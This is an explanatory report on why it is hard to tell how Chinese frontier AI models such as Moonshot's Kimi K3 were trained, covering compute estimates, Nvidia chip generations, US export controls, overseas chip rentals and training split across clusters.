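# Why it is hard to tell how China's frontier AI models are trained, and what evidence remains

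## What would it mean to know how a frontier model was developed?

Kimi K3 is a large language model that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched in July 2026. Moonshot ranked it behind only the best American models of that month, and released the model itself for anyone to download on 27 July. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The accompanying specification page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists the number of layers, the vocabulary size and the scores on more than forty tests. It does not give the amount of training text or the machines used for training. It mentions Nvidia's H20 chips only as the hardware on which Moonshot ran some of the tests. The company had disclosed more a year earlier, when its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) put the training text of K3's predecessor at 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

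Outside accounts of the hardware differ. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in July that Moonshot had used Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He published no evidence, as The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* (2026) pointed out, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. The news site The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Moonshot pooled capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single one had enough of the right chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. In November, the researcher Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a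 forensic study of the models' downloadable files. DePue found patterns in K3 that match the GB200 or GB300, but could not tell from them where the chips had been.

So outsiders can inspect every number in K3 and still disagree about how Moonshot made it. The same is largely true of other leading Chinese models. This uncertainty matters more for China than elsewhere because the United States restricts sales of the best training chips to Chinese companies.

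### What goes into a model

A language model consists of weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, its total parameters, but uses only some of them for each token. In nearly every layer, a small routing mechanism picks 16 out of 896 groups of weights, known as experts. Together with the parts that every token passes through, these make up 104 billion active parameters, under 4% of the total. The amount of arithmetic in training grows with the active number, so it is more useful than the total for estimating compute. However, outsiders can easily get it wrong. Before the weights came out, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated 50 billion active parameters, about half the figure that Moonshot then published.

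Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes it into something people can use. K2's post-training included a large set of synthetic examples of tool use, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Post-training can produce a new product without a new pre-training run. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appeared in November 2026, is K3 with further post-training and has the same 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored 3.5 points higher than K3 on *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams. Counting the two models as separate pre-training efforts would count most of the work twice.

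Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Most developers do the arithmetic on GPUs, chips that Nvidia and others first designed for video-game graphics and that also suit the repetitive arithmetic of machine learning. (The broader term "accelerator" also covers similar chips such as Huawei's Ascend.) An Nvidia H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, or about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. No training run reaches that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Utilisation is the share of rated speed that goes into useful training arithmetic, and DePue assumes 35% for recent Chinese models. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 4,000 H100s for about twelve weeks. The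 chips would have to work as a cluster, joined by a fast network so that they can share one job.

All of this describes the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Developers also run experiments, train smaller trial models and make attempts that fail. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, compared final runs with the research spending that two Chinese developers disclosed when they went public, and found that the final runs accounted for less than half of it. The compute used for K3 can therefore mean the compute for its final run or for its whole development, and a figure for the final run is a poor guide to how many chips Moonshot needed to develop K3.

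### Five questions

"How was it developed?" is really several questions:

1. How much compute did training take?
2. Which chips did the arithmetic?
3. Where did the chips stand, and who owned them?
4. Was the developer's access to them lawful?
5. What else went in: which data, which methods, and which other models' outputs?

People often run these together, and headlines nearly always do. Yet an answer to one seldom answers another.

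A model's weights may show what type of chip trained it but not where the chip was, because a GB300 in Thailand and one in Beijing do the same arithmetic and would leave the same pattern. DePue says explicitly that the match for K3 does not establish where the chips were, how Moonshot got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. The match fits Kratsios's account and The Information's equally well, and each could be true of a different part of the work.

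Knowing where chips are does not show how a developer obtained them either. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's latest chips, and that the chips were believed to be in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how DeepSeek had obtained them, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Smugglers might have brought them in, or a foreign subsidiary might have bought them and sent them on, and a different party would be responsible in each case.

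Evidence that a company used a restricted chip does not prove that it broke the law. American rules mostly govern where a chip goes and who buys it. They have largely not covered remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network. An Nvidia chip can sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", the fund manager Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* also concluded that, as far as it could tell, Chinese companies are allowed to rent such chips abroad. Restricted chips inside China are presumed to be there unlawfully, though even then the paperwork can be missing. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, described financing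 records, first seen by Bloomberg, for 32 servers in the western city of Qingyang. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had a US licence for them, and Moonshot disputes the records. The rental dates from August 2026, so even if the records are genuine, those servers cannot have trained the K3 model that Moonshot released in July.

The type of chip also doesn't establish how much compute was used. DePue matched K3 to one generation of Nvidia hardware, but still put the size of the cluster between 1,000 and 8,000 GPUs, with a best estimate of 2,000 to 3,000. Even the size of the cluster would not be enough, because a small cluster can do as much computation as a large one if it runs for longer, and Moonshot has not published the length of the run or the number of tokens.

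Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Whether Moonshot did this is a separate question from whether it obtained its chips legally. The technique itself is ordinary. According to the summary of K3's technical report in Diogenes / Oratis's *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of the model and then distilled them into one. American companies draw on Chinese models too. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that the US start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model. Disputes over distillation therefore turn on whose outputs a developer used, how many, and on what terms.

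### Which chips the United States controls

In this report, a controlled chip is one that nobody may export to China, or to Chinese-owned buyers, without a US licence. The list of controlled chips has changed several times.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of links between chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it legally to Chinese customers during 2023. In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed threshold, so the H800 also needed a licence. It also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, even for chips delivered to them in most other countries. Nvidia then offered the H20, which keeps fast memory but does far less arithmetic per second. Blablová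 and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describe both the H800 and the H20 as chips that Nvidia weakened to fit under the thresholds. The US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, and in July Nvidia announced that it would receive licences to resume sales.

In 2026 the US government eased its controls on the H200, a stronger relative of the H100, in return for 25% of the sales. AFP reports that few approvals have come easily, and Beijing has reportedly been reluctant to let companies buy. But a May 2026 memo reaffirmed the ban on selling the newer Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, and as of late 2026 the ban also covers Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

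The H100, H800, H20 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The Blackwell generation comprises the B200 and B300, and the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell GPUs with an Nvidia general-purpose processor. Figures collected by Blablová and Rahman show how far apart the generations are.

| Chip | Generation | Rated speed, 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Link speed between chips (GB/s) |
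|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Hopper | 989 | 80 | 900 |
| Nvidia B200 | Blackwell | 2,250 | 192 | 1,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | Blackwell | 2,500 | 288 | 1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Chinese-made | about 750 | 128 | 540 |

Analysts often count such chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. A B200 counts as roughly 2.3 H100s.

For an investigator, the legal difference between Hopper and Blackwell chips matters more than the difference in speed. A Hopper chip in a Chinese data centre may be an H800 bought lawfully in 2023, an H20 or H200 sold under licence, or a smuggled H100. A Blackwell chip in China is much harder to explain innocently, because its sale there would need a licence and nobody has reported one. Much of the argument over K3 is therefore about which generation of chip trained it.

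### The developers

Eight Chinese companies come up repeatedly in this debate. Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek out of a hedge fund, and it startled investors with a cheap and capable model in early 2025. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Three classmates from Tsinghua University founded it in March 2023, according to mtslive, in *7/16*, and its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate in the United States and worked at Google and Meta. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, also came out of Tsinghua and makes the GLM models. MiniMax is a start-up in Shanghai. Both Z.ai and MiniMax have sold shares to the public, so they have to publish accounts.

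The other four are large companies for which AI is one business among several. Alibaba runs online shops and one of China's biggest cloud services, and develops the Qwen models. ByteDance owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot. Meituan, known for food delivery, develops the LongCat models, and Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, develops the Ling models.

The companies' overlapping interests make it harder to tell who owned the chips. Alibaba and Meituan have each led a funding round for Moonshot, and Alibaba both uses computing power and rents it out.

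They also use different hardware. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips other than GPUs, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the weights. Z.ai advertises an image model as trained only on domestic chips. Both models look like exceptions. Epoch AI's researchers guessed from job postings that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference (running a finished model for users) but rarely to pre-train large models (*What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, 2026).

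### Who needs the answers

Export-control officials have the most immediate use for this knowledge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after K3's launch that sanctions were "on the table", along with the entity list, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American suppliers may not serve without a licence. Officials need to know who owns the chips and what route they took, because the remedy depends on both. If the servers were smuggled, the remedy is customs work and prosecutions. If Moonshot rented its chips in Thailand from a lawful owner, there may be nobody to prosecute, and the government would have to change the rules on renting. The amount of compute hardly matters for a single violation, but it matters a good deal for judging whether the controls work.

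In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman expected hardware to hold China back substantially for at least the rest of the decade. K3's benchmark scores are compatible with that forecast being right or wrong, because they don't show how much compute its training took. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, has said the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so concentrated on research and efficiency, and Moonshot claims that K3's design gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of training as K2's did. If K3 really took little compute, then restricting chips gives the United States less time than supporters of the restrictions hope. If it took a great deal, on Blackwells that Moonshot was not supposed to have, then chips still matter and the controls have gaps.

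Safety evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, would use a compute figure to decide which models to examine first. The European Union's AI Act already uses compute in a similar way, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Evaluators would also like to know about data and distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers may have picked up some of its behavior, good or bad, and a test designed for one may also suit the other.

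Rival developers want to know what they are competing with. Anthropic and OpenAI have both complained of Chinese companies distilling their models, and with evidence of how it happened, they would know which accounts to close and which outputs to guard. By contrast, they could adopt an efficient new architecture themselves, and Moonshot has published much of K3's. Chinese competitors also want to know which hardware was used. A company deciding whether to move its next pre-training run to Huawei chips would want to know whether any frontier developer has managed it, and how much time and how many engineers it took.

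## Where do Chinese developers get their computing power?

ByteDance runs its own chips in China, has arranged to use a large cluster in Malaysia, and was in parallel talks about more capacity in Indonesia, The Decoder reported. Other developers also combine sources, and each source leaves different records.

| Source | Who owns the chips | Where they stand | Lawful under US rules? | What an outsider could find |
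|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought before the bans | The developer or its parent company | China | Yes | Older company papers and announcements |
| Nvidia chips permitted for China (H20, H200, some workstation cards) | The developer or a Chinese cloud company | China | Yes, with a licence where the chip needs one | Sales and customs totals, rarely a buyer's name |
| Chinese-made chips | The developer or a Chinese cloud company | Mostly China | Disputed for some Huawei chips | Makers' sales figures, developers' own announcements |
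| Rental from a Chinese cloud | The cloud company | China | Depends on how the cloud company got the chips | Financing records, tenders, leaks |
| Purchase by a subsidiary abroad | The Chinese group | Malaysia and elsewhere | Only with a licence | Import totals, company registers |
| Rental abroad | Usually a non-Chinese company | South-East Asia, Japan, possibly Europe | Widely treated as lawful until November 2026; large rentals now need a licence | Chip imports, building permits, the owner's accounts |
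| Diverted chips | Middlemen, then Chinese buyers | China | No | Indictments, seizures, leaked papers |

### Chips inside China

DeepSeek is the best-known developer with its own early stock of chips. It built up a sizeable cluster of Nvidia chips before the American bans took effect, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times in November 2025 for a report also published in The Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. They described DeepSeek as an exception because it trained at home while its rivals went abroad. The bans applied to new deliveries, so companies could keep using the chips they had. But an old stock shows only what a developer could have used. DeepSeek may have trained its 2026 models on its early cluster alone, or it may also have used newer chips, as the US official who spoke to Reuters alleged.

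Nvidia has also sold weaker chips to China with the US government's permission. The government stopped sales of one of these chips, the H20, in 2025. *Huang ‘Disappointed’ as Chinese Government Restricts Use of Nvidia AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Nvidia missed out on $2.5 billion of projected revenue in one quarter as a result. That August, President Trump agreed to let sales resume in exchange for 15% of the proceeds.

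A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 sets the terms for exporting the stronger H200 (Federal Register, 2026). It sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP), the rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, compared with 36,000 for a B200. If a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is under a set limit, officials consider exports from the United States to China case by case. They presume denial if the chips would come from a third country or go to a Chinese company's unit abroad. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists further conditions, including sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, and checks on the customer and on remote access. On the same day as the rule, Trump imposed a 25% duty on such chips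 when they pass through the United States from foreign factories.

A lawfully imported H200 should therefore have a licence file, an American test record and a customs entry. Officials, unlike outsiders, can see these records for a particular chip, so a US official who alleges that someone smuggled an H200 can check the allegation against them.

The Chinese government has also restricted purchases of foreign chips. In January 2026 it asked technology companies to pause H200 orders until regulators decided how many domestic chips buyers must purchase with them, according to ServerNews' *Безоблачно*. By November it was blocking H200s at the border, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. It had already banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%,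 FT reports* (2026). In September 2025 China's internet regulator told ByteDance and other large companies not to buy the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the US limits.

Chinese companies still bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Some Blackwell products, such as the RTX Pro 6000D, reach China lawfully, but the ban covers data-centre chips such as the B200 and B300. The permitted cards mostly suit lighter work such as prefill, in which a model processes a user's prompt before it answers.

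Chinese-made chips are scarce. Tom's Hardware puts 2026 supply at up to 3.5 million, including 1.6 million from Huawei, against demand well above 5 million. The Financial Times' sources agreed with Epoch AI's guess that Chinese developers use these chips mainly for inference. DeepSeek differs here too, as it will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips, and Huawei has stationed engineers at DeepSeek's Hangzhou headquarters, according to the AFP overview in The Korea Times.

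In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the export controls, warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risks breaking US rules, even though Huawei is a Chinese company. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the possible penalties include fines, loss of export privileges and prison. A Chinese developer with little American business may not worry much about these penalties.

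A developer can also rent computing power from a Chinese cloud company, as MiniMax does and as Moonshot reportedly did from at least two providers at once. The developer then has no chip purchases to record. Whether the arrangement is lawful depends on how the cloud company got its chips. According to The Vanguard USA, a report in October 2026 linked 32 B300 chips to the state-owned operator China Telecom through an exposed monitoring tool. This link does not show who used the chips.

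Some work has to stay in China regardless of chip supply because Chinese technology companies may not move private data out of the country, according to the Financial Times' sources. A developer customising a model on a Chinese client's records must therefore do that training in China, even if it pre-trained the model in Malaysia.

Diverted chips are another source of computing power. A B300 rack that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. The price suggests that a few were getting through and that buyers wanted many more. Prosecutors sometimes document such shipments in detail, as in the American case against employees of the server maker Super Micro, but they may still not identify the final user. In March 2025, Singapore charged three men with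 fraud in cases that reportedly involved Nvidia chips for China and that local media linked to DeepSeek. Singapore's government found that the servers had gone from the United States to Singapore and on to Malaysia, but did not know their final destination, according to the AFP story in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

### Training in other countries

Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that by November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across South-East Asia. They had seen a steady increase in such work since April, when Washington restricted the H20. Chinese companies typically signed leases with non-Chinese firms that owned and ran the data centres. One Singapore operator called the region "an obvious choice" and said the arrangement was fully legal. Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance responded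 to the newspaper's questions. The report is good evidence that the practice existed. It names the model families, Qwen and Doubao, but is weak evidence about any one model because it doesn't identify the data centres, model versions or number of chips.

Earlier that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the results back to China. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, Fortune reported. Servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods there, and data centres were free to choose their customers, although the ministry added that circumventing export controls was illegal. Developers who work this way can train models outside China without moving the chips, so even an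 accurate customs record of the chips would not show that they were used for a Chinese model.

Two newer reports concern much larger amounts of hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asian data centres from the American cloud company Oracle. That is more than thirty times DePue's best estimate of the number in K3's training cluster. Tencent may not use all of them for training, because Chinese companies also use data centres in the region to serve customers outside China.

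CNBC reported in autumn 2026 that Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell GPUs. Moonshot wanted them mainly for inference but also asked about training. The talks took place after the White House had accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand. One source told CNBC of a proposal that Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. The talks do not show that Moonshot leased any of these GPUs, and they cannot explain how it trained K3, which it had already released.

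### From chip maker to tenant

A rented chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. The clearest published example is a planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, which the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026. Nvidia makes the chips, and Aivres, a server maker, supplies them in 500 racks of 72 GPUs each. Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian firm, formally owns and operates the racks, according to Tom's Hardware, and ByteDance uses them for research and development. Nvidia said this was legal as long as the cluster complied with US export controls.

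The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani told the Journal that it was then operating with about $100 million of hardware, according to Reuters' account in The Standard. An outsider who saw only an order worth about 25 times Aolani's existing hardware might well ask who was behind it, but no document in the sale of the racks has to name ByteDance.

A data centre's building and the computers in it often belong to different companies. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reported that Oracle had agreed that year to lease data centres on the Indonesian island of Batam from a Singapore company, DayOne. DayOne is the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS, and the research firm SemiAnalysis named ByteDance as DayOne's largest customer by far, with Oracle second, according to The Edge Singapore. So a Chinese-linked company can own the building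 while an American one runs the computers, and knowing who owns and runs them does not show whose models the computers train.

A reseller can also stand between the operator and the tenant. Datasection, a Japanese company that used to sell marketing services, owns a site near Osaka with thousands of Blackwell chips. An article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, cites people with knowledge of the deal as saying that Datasection has more than $1.2 billion of contracts tied to Tencent, made through a third-party partner. Most of Datasection's first batch of chips is under contract to Tencent for three years, according to Webull, a trading platform. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree that Tencent uses the chips.

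Renting chips can be hard to separate from buying them. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, got access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips by renting 32 racks in Indonesia, in a deal worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator was the legal buyer, but it bought the chips only after finding its Chinese client, according to Wall Street Journal findings relayed in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. It troubled American politicians that the purchase had depended on a Chinese customer from the start.

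| Link in the chain | Example | Records an outsider might find | Do they show the final user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Revenue by customers' billing address, until July 2025 | No |
| Server builder | Aivres | Customs entries for servers | No, at most the next buyer |
| Data-centre owner | DayOne | Land, building and power permits | No, at most the cloud operator |
| Cloud operator | Aolani, Oracle, Datasection | Accounts and contract announcements, if it is a listed company | Occasionally |
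| Reseller | Datasection's partner | Usually none | Seldom |
| Tenant | ByteDance, Tencent | Total spending, if it is a listed company | Yes, but without the site or the chips |

Public records normally don't identify the final user once computing power is leased. Governments keep records of the earlier steps, which involve moving goods or constructing buildings. But a lease of computing time moves no goods across a border, and the two parties can keep its terms private. If a reseller is involved, even the operator's own contract may name someone other than the final user.

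This is why nearly everything the public knows about the cases above comes from people who talked to journalists. Their accounts are often specific and have tended to agree. But large deals involve more people and attract more attention, so the published cases are probably not typical. If DePue is right that 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs were enough for K3, a cluster that size could sit in a rented hall without anyone outside the deal hearing about it.

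Chip sales and import totals are easier to find but much less specific. The share of Nvidia's revenue from customers with Singapore billing addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls began, according to a JPMorgan report summarised in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand also became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). These figures are consistent with a boom in rentals to Chinese companies, but also with diversion into China and ordinary local demand. Chips billed to Singapore may also be delivered elsewhere.

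### The law on buying and renting

The October 2023 licence requirement governs purchases by companies headquartered in China. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is there, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised at the time. The same rule applies to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

Renting computing power seemed to fall outside US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that cloud companies had relied on that understanding for nearly twenty years.

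In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI diffusion rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, giving the US government a say over the large foreign clusters that Chinese companies rent. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

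This made it unclear whether BIS still enforced the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned buyers outside the countries that had needed licences before, because the diffusion rule had absorbed that requirement. Some Chinese companies reportedly used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy the chips directly. According to Tom's Hardware, one source told the South China Morning Post that the total was probably in the hundreds of thousands, but NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* called the number unclear.

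On 31 May 2026, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the 2023 requirement had applied all along and that Chinese-owned buyers need a licence everywhere outside the United States. "Bona fide" data centre operators could keep using and servicing chips already in place "until further notice". The guidance does not define a bona fide operator or mention renting. Under it, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia could not buy a B200 without a licence but could apparently still rent one from another company there.

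That changed on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know that it gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is equivalent to 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to National Law Review. An operator that lawfully imported its chips also needs a licence if it later starts renting that much of their capacity to Chinese customers. Operators that were already renting out "significant" amounts must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

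The threshold is low compared with frontier training. At the 35% utilisation that DePue assumes, 333 B200s would need more than fourteen months for a run of 10^25 FLOP. DePue's best estimate for K3's cluster is at least six times the threshold, and the clusters that Moonshot discussed in Europe would be about twenty-four times the threshold if they used B200s. If Moonshot wanted to repeat K3's training abroad, the company renting it the chips would now almost certainly need American permission.

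The BIS rule targets the link between data centres and their users, where the public record ends. A chip seller must find out how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company. If companies comply, sellers, operators and BIS will hold files that connect particular clusters to their final users, but journalists and researchers will not have access to them.

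The rule does not cover all computing capacity. Data centres that supply only commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks a TikTok user's next video, do not trigger the licence requirement if the exporter reports the arrangement. This exception excludes systems that generate new content, but the same chips can rank videos or train a chatbot, so an outsider could not distinguish the two uses by counting GPUs. According to National Law Review, the rule also does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. Chinese developers could plausibly use such chips, since ByteDance has previously rented advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle, according to ServerNews.

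A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. American-owned recipients are exempt if their suppliers report monthly, so Oracle could bring chips into Malaysia without this licence. It would still need permission to supply Tencent above the threshold, because the restriction on serving Chinese tenants has no exception for American operators, according to WilmerHale.

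The legal status of older rentals is now in dispute. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already covered cases in which a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke this requirement to come forward. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, calls such claims about past deals contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The claims are also hard to reconcile with BIS's own earlier advice. If ByteDance took most of Aolani's capacity in Malaysia, the arrangement that Nvidia called legal in March would have needed a licence on BIS's reading.

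BIS may also have exceeded the authority Congress has given it. The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the US House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would authorise BIS to control remote access in the same way as exports, with licences and penalties. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it is enacted first. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. A data centre that challenged the November rule in court could cite that support against BIS.

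### Nvidia's own limit

Nvidia has also been restricting rentals. It has told cloud companies to sell no more than 49% of their services to Chinese customers, five people told the Financial Times in November 2026. The limit applies worldwide, but only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff began telling customers about it verbally in the summer, and the company neither confirmed nor denied it when AFP asked. CNBC separately reported that Nvidia would not sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Both reported limits are just under the threshold that BIS later set for a "primary" user.

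An operator with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 to a Chinese developer and still meet Nvidia's conditions, even though those chips would total more than fourteen times the new threshold of 12 million TPP.

Nvidia has also cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half and required South-East Asian providers to use its tracking software if they want to become official partners. It may well know more than any outsider about where its chips are. But its cap will make it harder for outsiders to estimate how many chips a Chinese tenant can use. When one company rented a whole site, an investigator who identified the site and the tenant had a fair idea of that number. Operators that follow the cap will have Chinese and non-Chinese tenants in the same building, and import records for the building will not show how many chips each can use.

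## Can one model be trained on several clusters?

A developer that cannot get enough chips in one place may be able to train the same model in several. Moonshot reportedly used at least two Chinese cloud providers, and Nvidia's cap on rentals will lead other tenants to do the same. Whether this works depends on the stage of development, because some stages need thousands of similar chips on one fast network, while others run well on whatever machines are available. A statement such as "trained on Huawei chips" can therefore be true of one stage and false of the others.

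### From first experiments to final tests

Development starts with small experiments that compare designs and data. Each needs only a few machines, so researchers can run them wherever chips are available. Together, though, the experiments use a lot of compute. The hardware analyst Ryan Cunningham estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of a programme's compute (Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*).

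Pre-training is the stage that most needs a single cluster. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips in just under two months, using 2.66 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.

The next stage is context extension, in which the developer trains the model on longer texts so that it can handle long documents. DeepSeek extended V3's context from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 in 119,000 GPU-hours, or roughly two and a half days on the same cluster. For the American open model Olmo 3, this stage took about a day on 1,024 GPUs (*Olmo 3* (2025)). Context extension also needs a fast network, but it is short enough that a developer could rent a different cluster for it.

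Reinforcement learning is easier to split across clusters. Many copies of the model attempt tasks (the attempts are called rollouts), programs score the answers, and a separate group of chips uses the scores to update the weights. Only the updating needs a tightly connected cluster. The copies don't have to communicate with each other, and they can use slightly outdated weights until the next version arrives.

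Alibaba already splits a model's training between clusters. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that updates the weights on H800s and generates some of the answers on H20s in a separate cluster. Sending new weights for a 32-billion-parameter model to the other cluster took about two minutes, but the copies of the model there kept generating answers meanwhile and lost less than ten seconds. On tasks with long answers, the H20s took only 49% to 79% as long as H800s of equal total cost. In a production job on more than 3,000 GPUs, Alibaba used five GPUs to generate answers for every one that updated the weights.

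The chips that generate answers can even come from different makers. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) ran single training jobs across three clusters: one of Nvidia H800s, one of chips from the Chinese maker Iluvatar, and one of a chip listed as the A910X, apparently a Huawei Ascend. A link of only 20 gigabits per second (Gbps) joined the clusters, and only the H800s updated the model. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, but some of the researchers work at StepFun, a Chinese model developer, and the paper describes mixed pools of chips as a normal result of upgrades and procurement limits.

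Developers also use finished models to write synthetic data (artificial training examples). Each copy of a model works independently, so this can happen anywhere and at any time, including before pre-training. Evaluation is just as flexible, and it can use a lot of compute because developers test many intermediate versions.

### Why pre-training needs a fast network

In each step of pre-training, the chips process a batch of text and compute how every weight should change. They then average their results, update the weights and start on the next batch. No chip can continue until the average arrives, so one slow chip or link delays them all.

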